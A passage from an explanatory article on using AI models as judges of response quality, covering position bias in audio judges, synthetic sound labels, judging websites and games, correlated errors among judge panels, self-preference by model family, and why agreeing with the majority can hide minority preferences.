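| Judge | Chose the same position in both orders | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | 55% | 58% |
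| GPT-Audio | 76% | 52% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 87% | 53% |
| Voxtral Small | 87% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking | 100% | 50% |

Swapping the order of the clips reveals position bias but can't correct it. If a judge always picks the same position, its two verdicts contradict each other and every pair ends in a tie. Sending the clips as separate files reduced GPT-Audio's position bias but didn't make it more accurate. On a different task, matching a voice to its speaker, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 88% to 50% with separate files.

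For some qualities of sound, developers can create labels without an AI judge. *SageLM* uses a speech generator to produce one happy and one sad reply to a request for a happy voice, so the right answer is known in advance. A small audio model initially got 38% of such judgments right, compared with 33% for random guessing among a win, a loss and a tie. Training it on labels for the content of answers lowered its accuracy to 30%, and adding 4,270 examples about sound raised it to 93%. This method works for obvious differences, such as happy versus sad, but not for deciding which of two happy voices people would prefer.

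### Judgments that depend on using the product

Chi and colleagues also tested current general-purpose models as judges, using the pairs of websites that Arena users had tried before voting. Gemini 3 Flash correctly predicted 65.6% of the votes from the code, 67.6% with a screenshot added, and 69.1% with a recording of an AI agent using each site. The recordings did not improve GPT 5.6 Luna's accuracy. Only one user voted on each pair, so it is hard to say how far 69.1% is from the best possible accuracy.

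Broken features are a clearer test of AI labels because they don't depend on taste. The researchers collected 323 features that users had reported as faulty in AI-built games and confirmed the faults by hand. GPT 5.6 Sol, a stronger model, identified 63.0% of them from the code and 71.1% when it could also play the game.

### Agreement between judges

AI judges can agree closely with one another. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), three more models relabeled 2,400 answers to legal questions. The preferred answer stayed the same in 91.7% of the resulting pairs and was reversed in only 1.2%. This suggests that the preferences don't depend much on one model's quirks. However, judges may agree because the label is right or because they share a bias (*JABER*, 2026).

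Shared mistakes also make a panel of judges less useful than its size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models provided only as much information as 2.0 to 2.4 independent ones, and that the best single judge did better than the panel. The usual formula for *n* equally correlated votes is:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. A correlation of 0.4 is enough to reduce nine votes to about two.

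Asking the same judge again can be even less informative. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the correlation between repeated verdicts was about 0.7 for MiniMax-M2.7 and at least 0.94 for Qwen3 models. If a judge is right 80% of the time, the majority of three independent verdicts would be right 89.6% of the time. With a correlation of 0.7, the majority would be right only about 80.5% of the time under the paper's statistical model.

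Judges from different companies still made correlated errors when they shared the same instructions, so mixing companies helps less than one might expect. Judges may also favor responses from their own model family, as all four families tested in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) did, so the choice of judges can affect which response wins.

### Agreement with the majority

Even a judge that perfectly predicts the majority's choice can fail to reflect many people's preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer a plain answer and 30% prefer a warm one. A judge that always picks the plain answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, while two randomly chosen people agree with each other only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The judge looks more reliable than a human annotator because it never picks the answer the minority prefers. This may partly explain why GPT-4 agreed with the UltraFeedback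 students slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

Adding judges doesn't solve this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that panels were poor at reproducing how people's answers differ, because the judges tend to make the same errors. A developer could instead ask a model to answer as different kinds of people. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) used such personas to train and test a system that combines ten judges. The paper acknowledges that the personas may miss real differences in preference, and that testing AI judges against AI-written opinions is circular. To find out whether a judge represents a particular group, a developer still has to collect labels from that group and compare the judge's verdicts with those labels alone.
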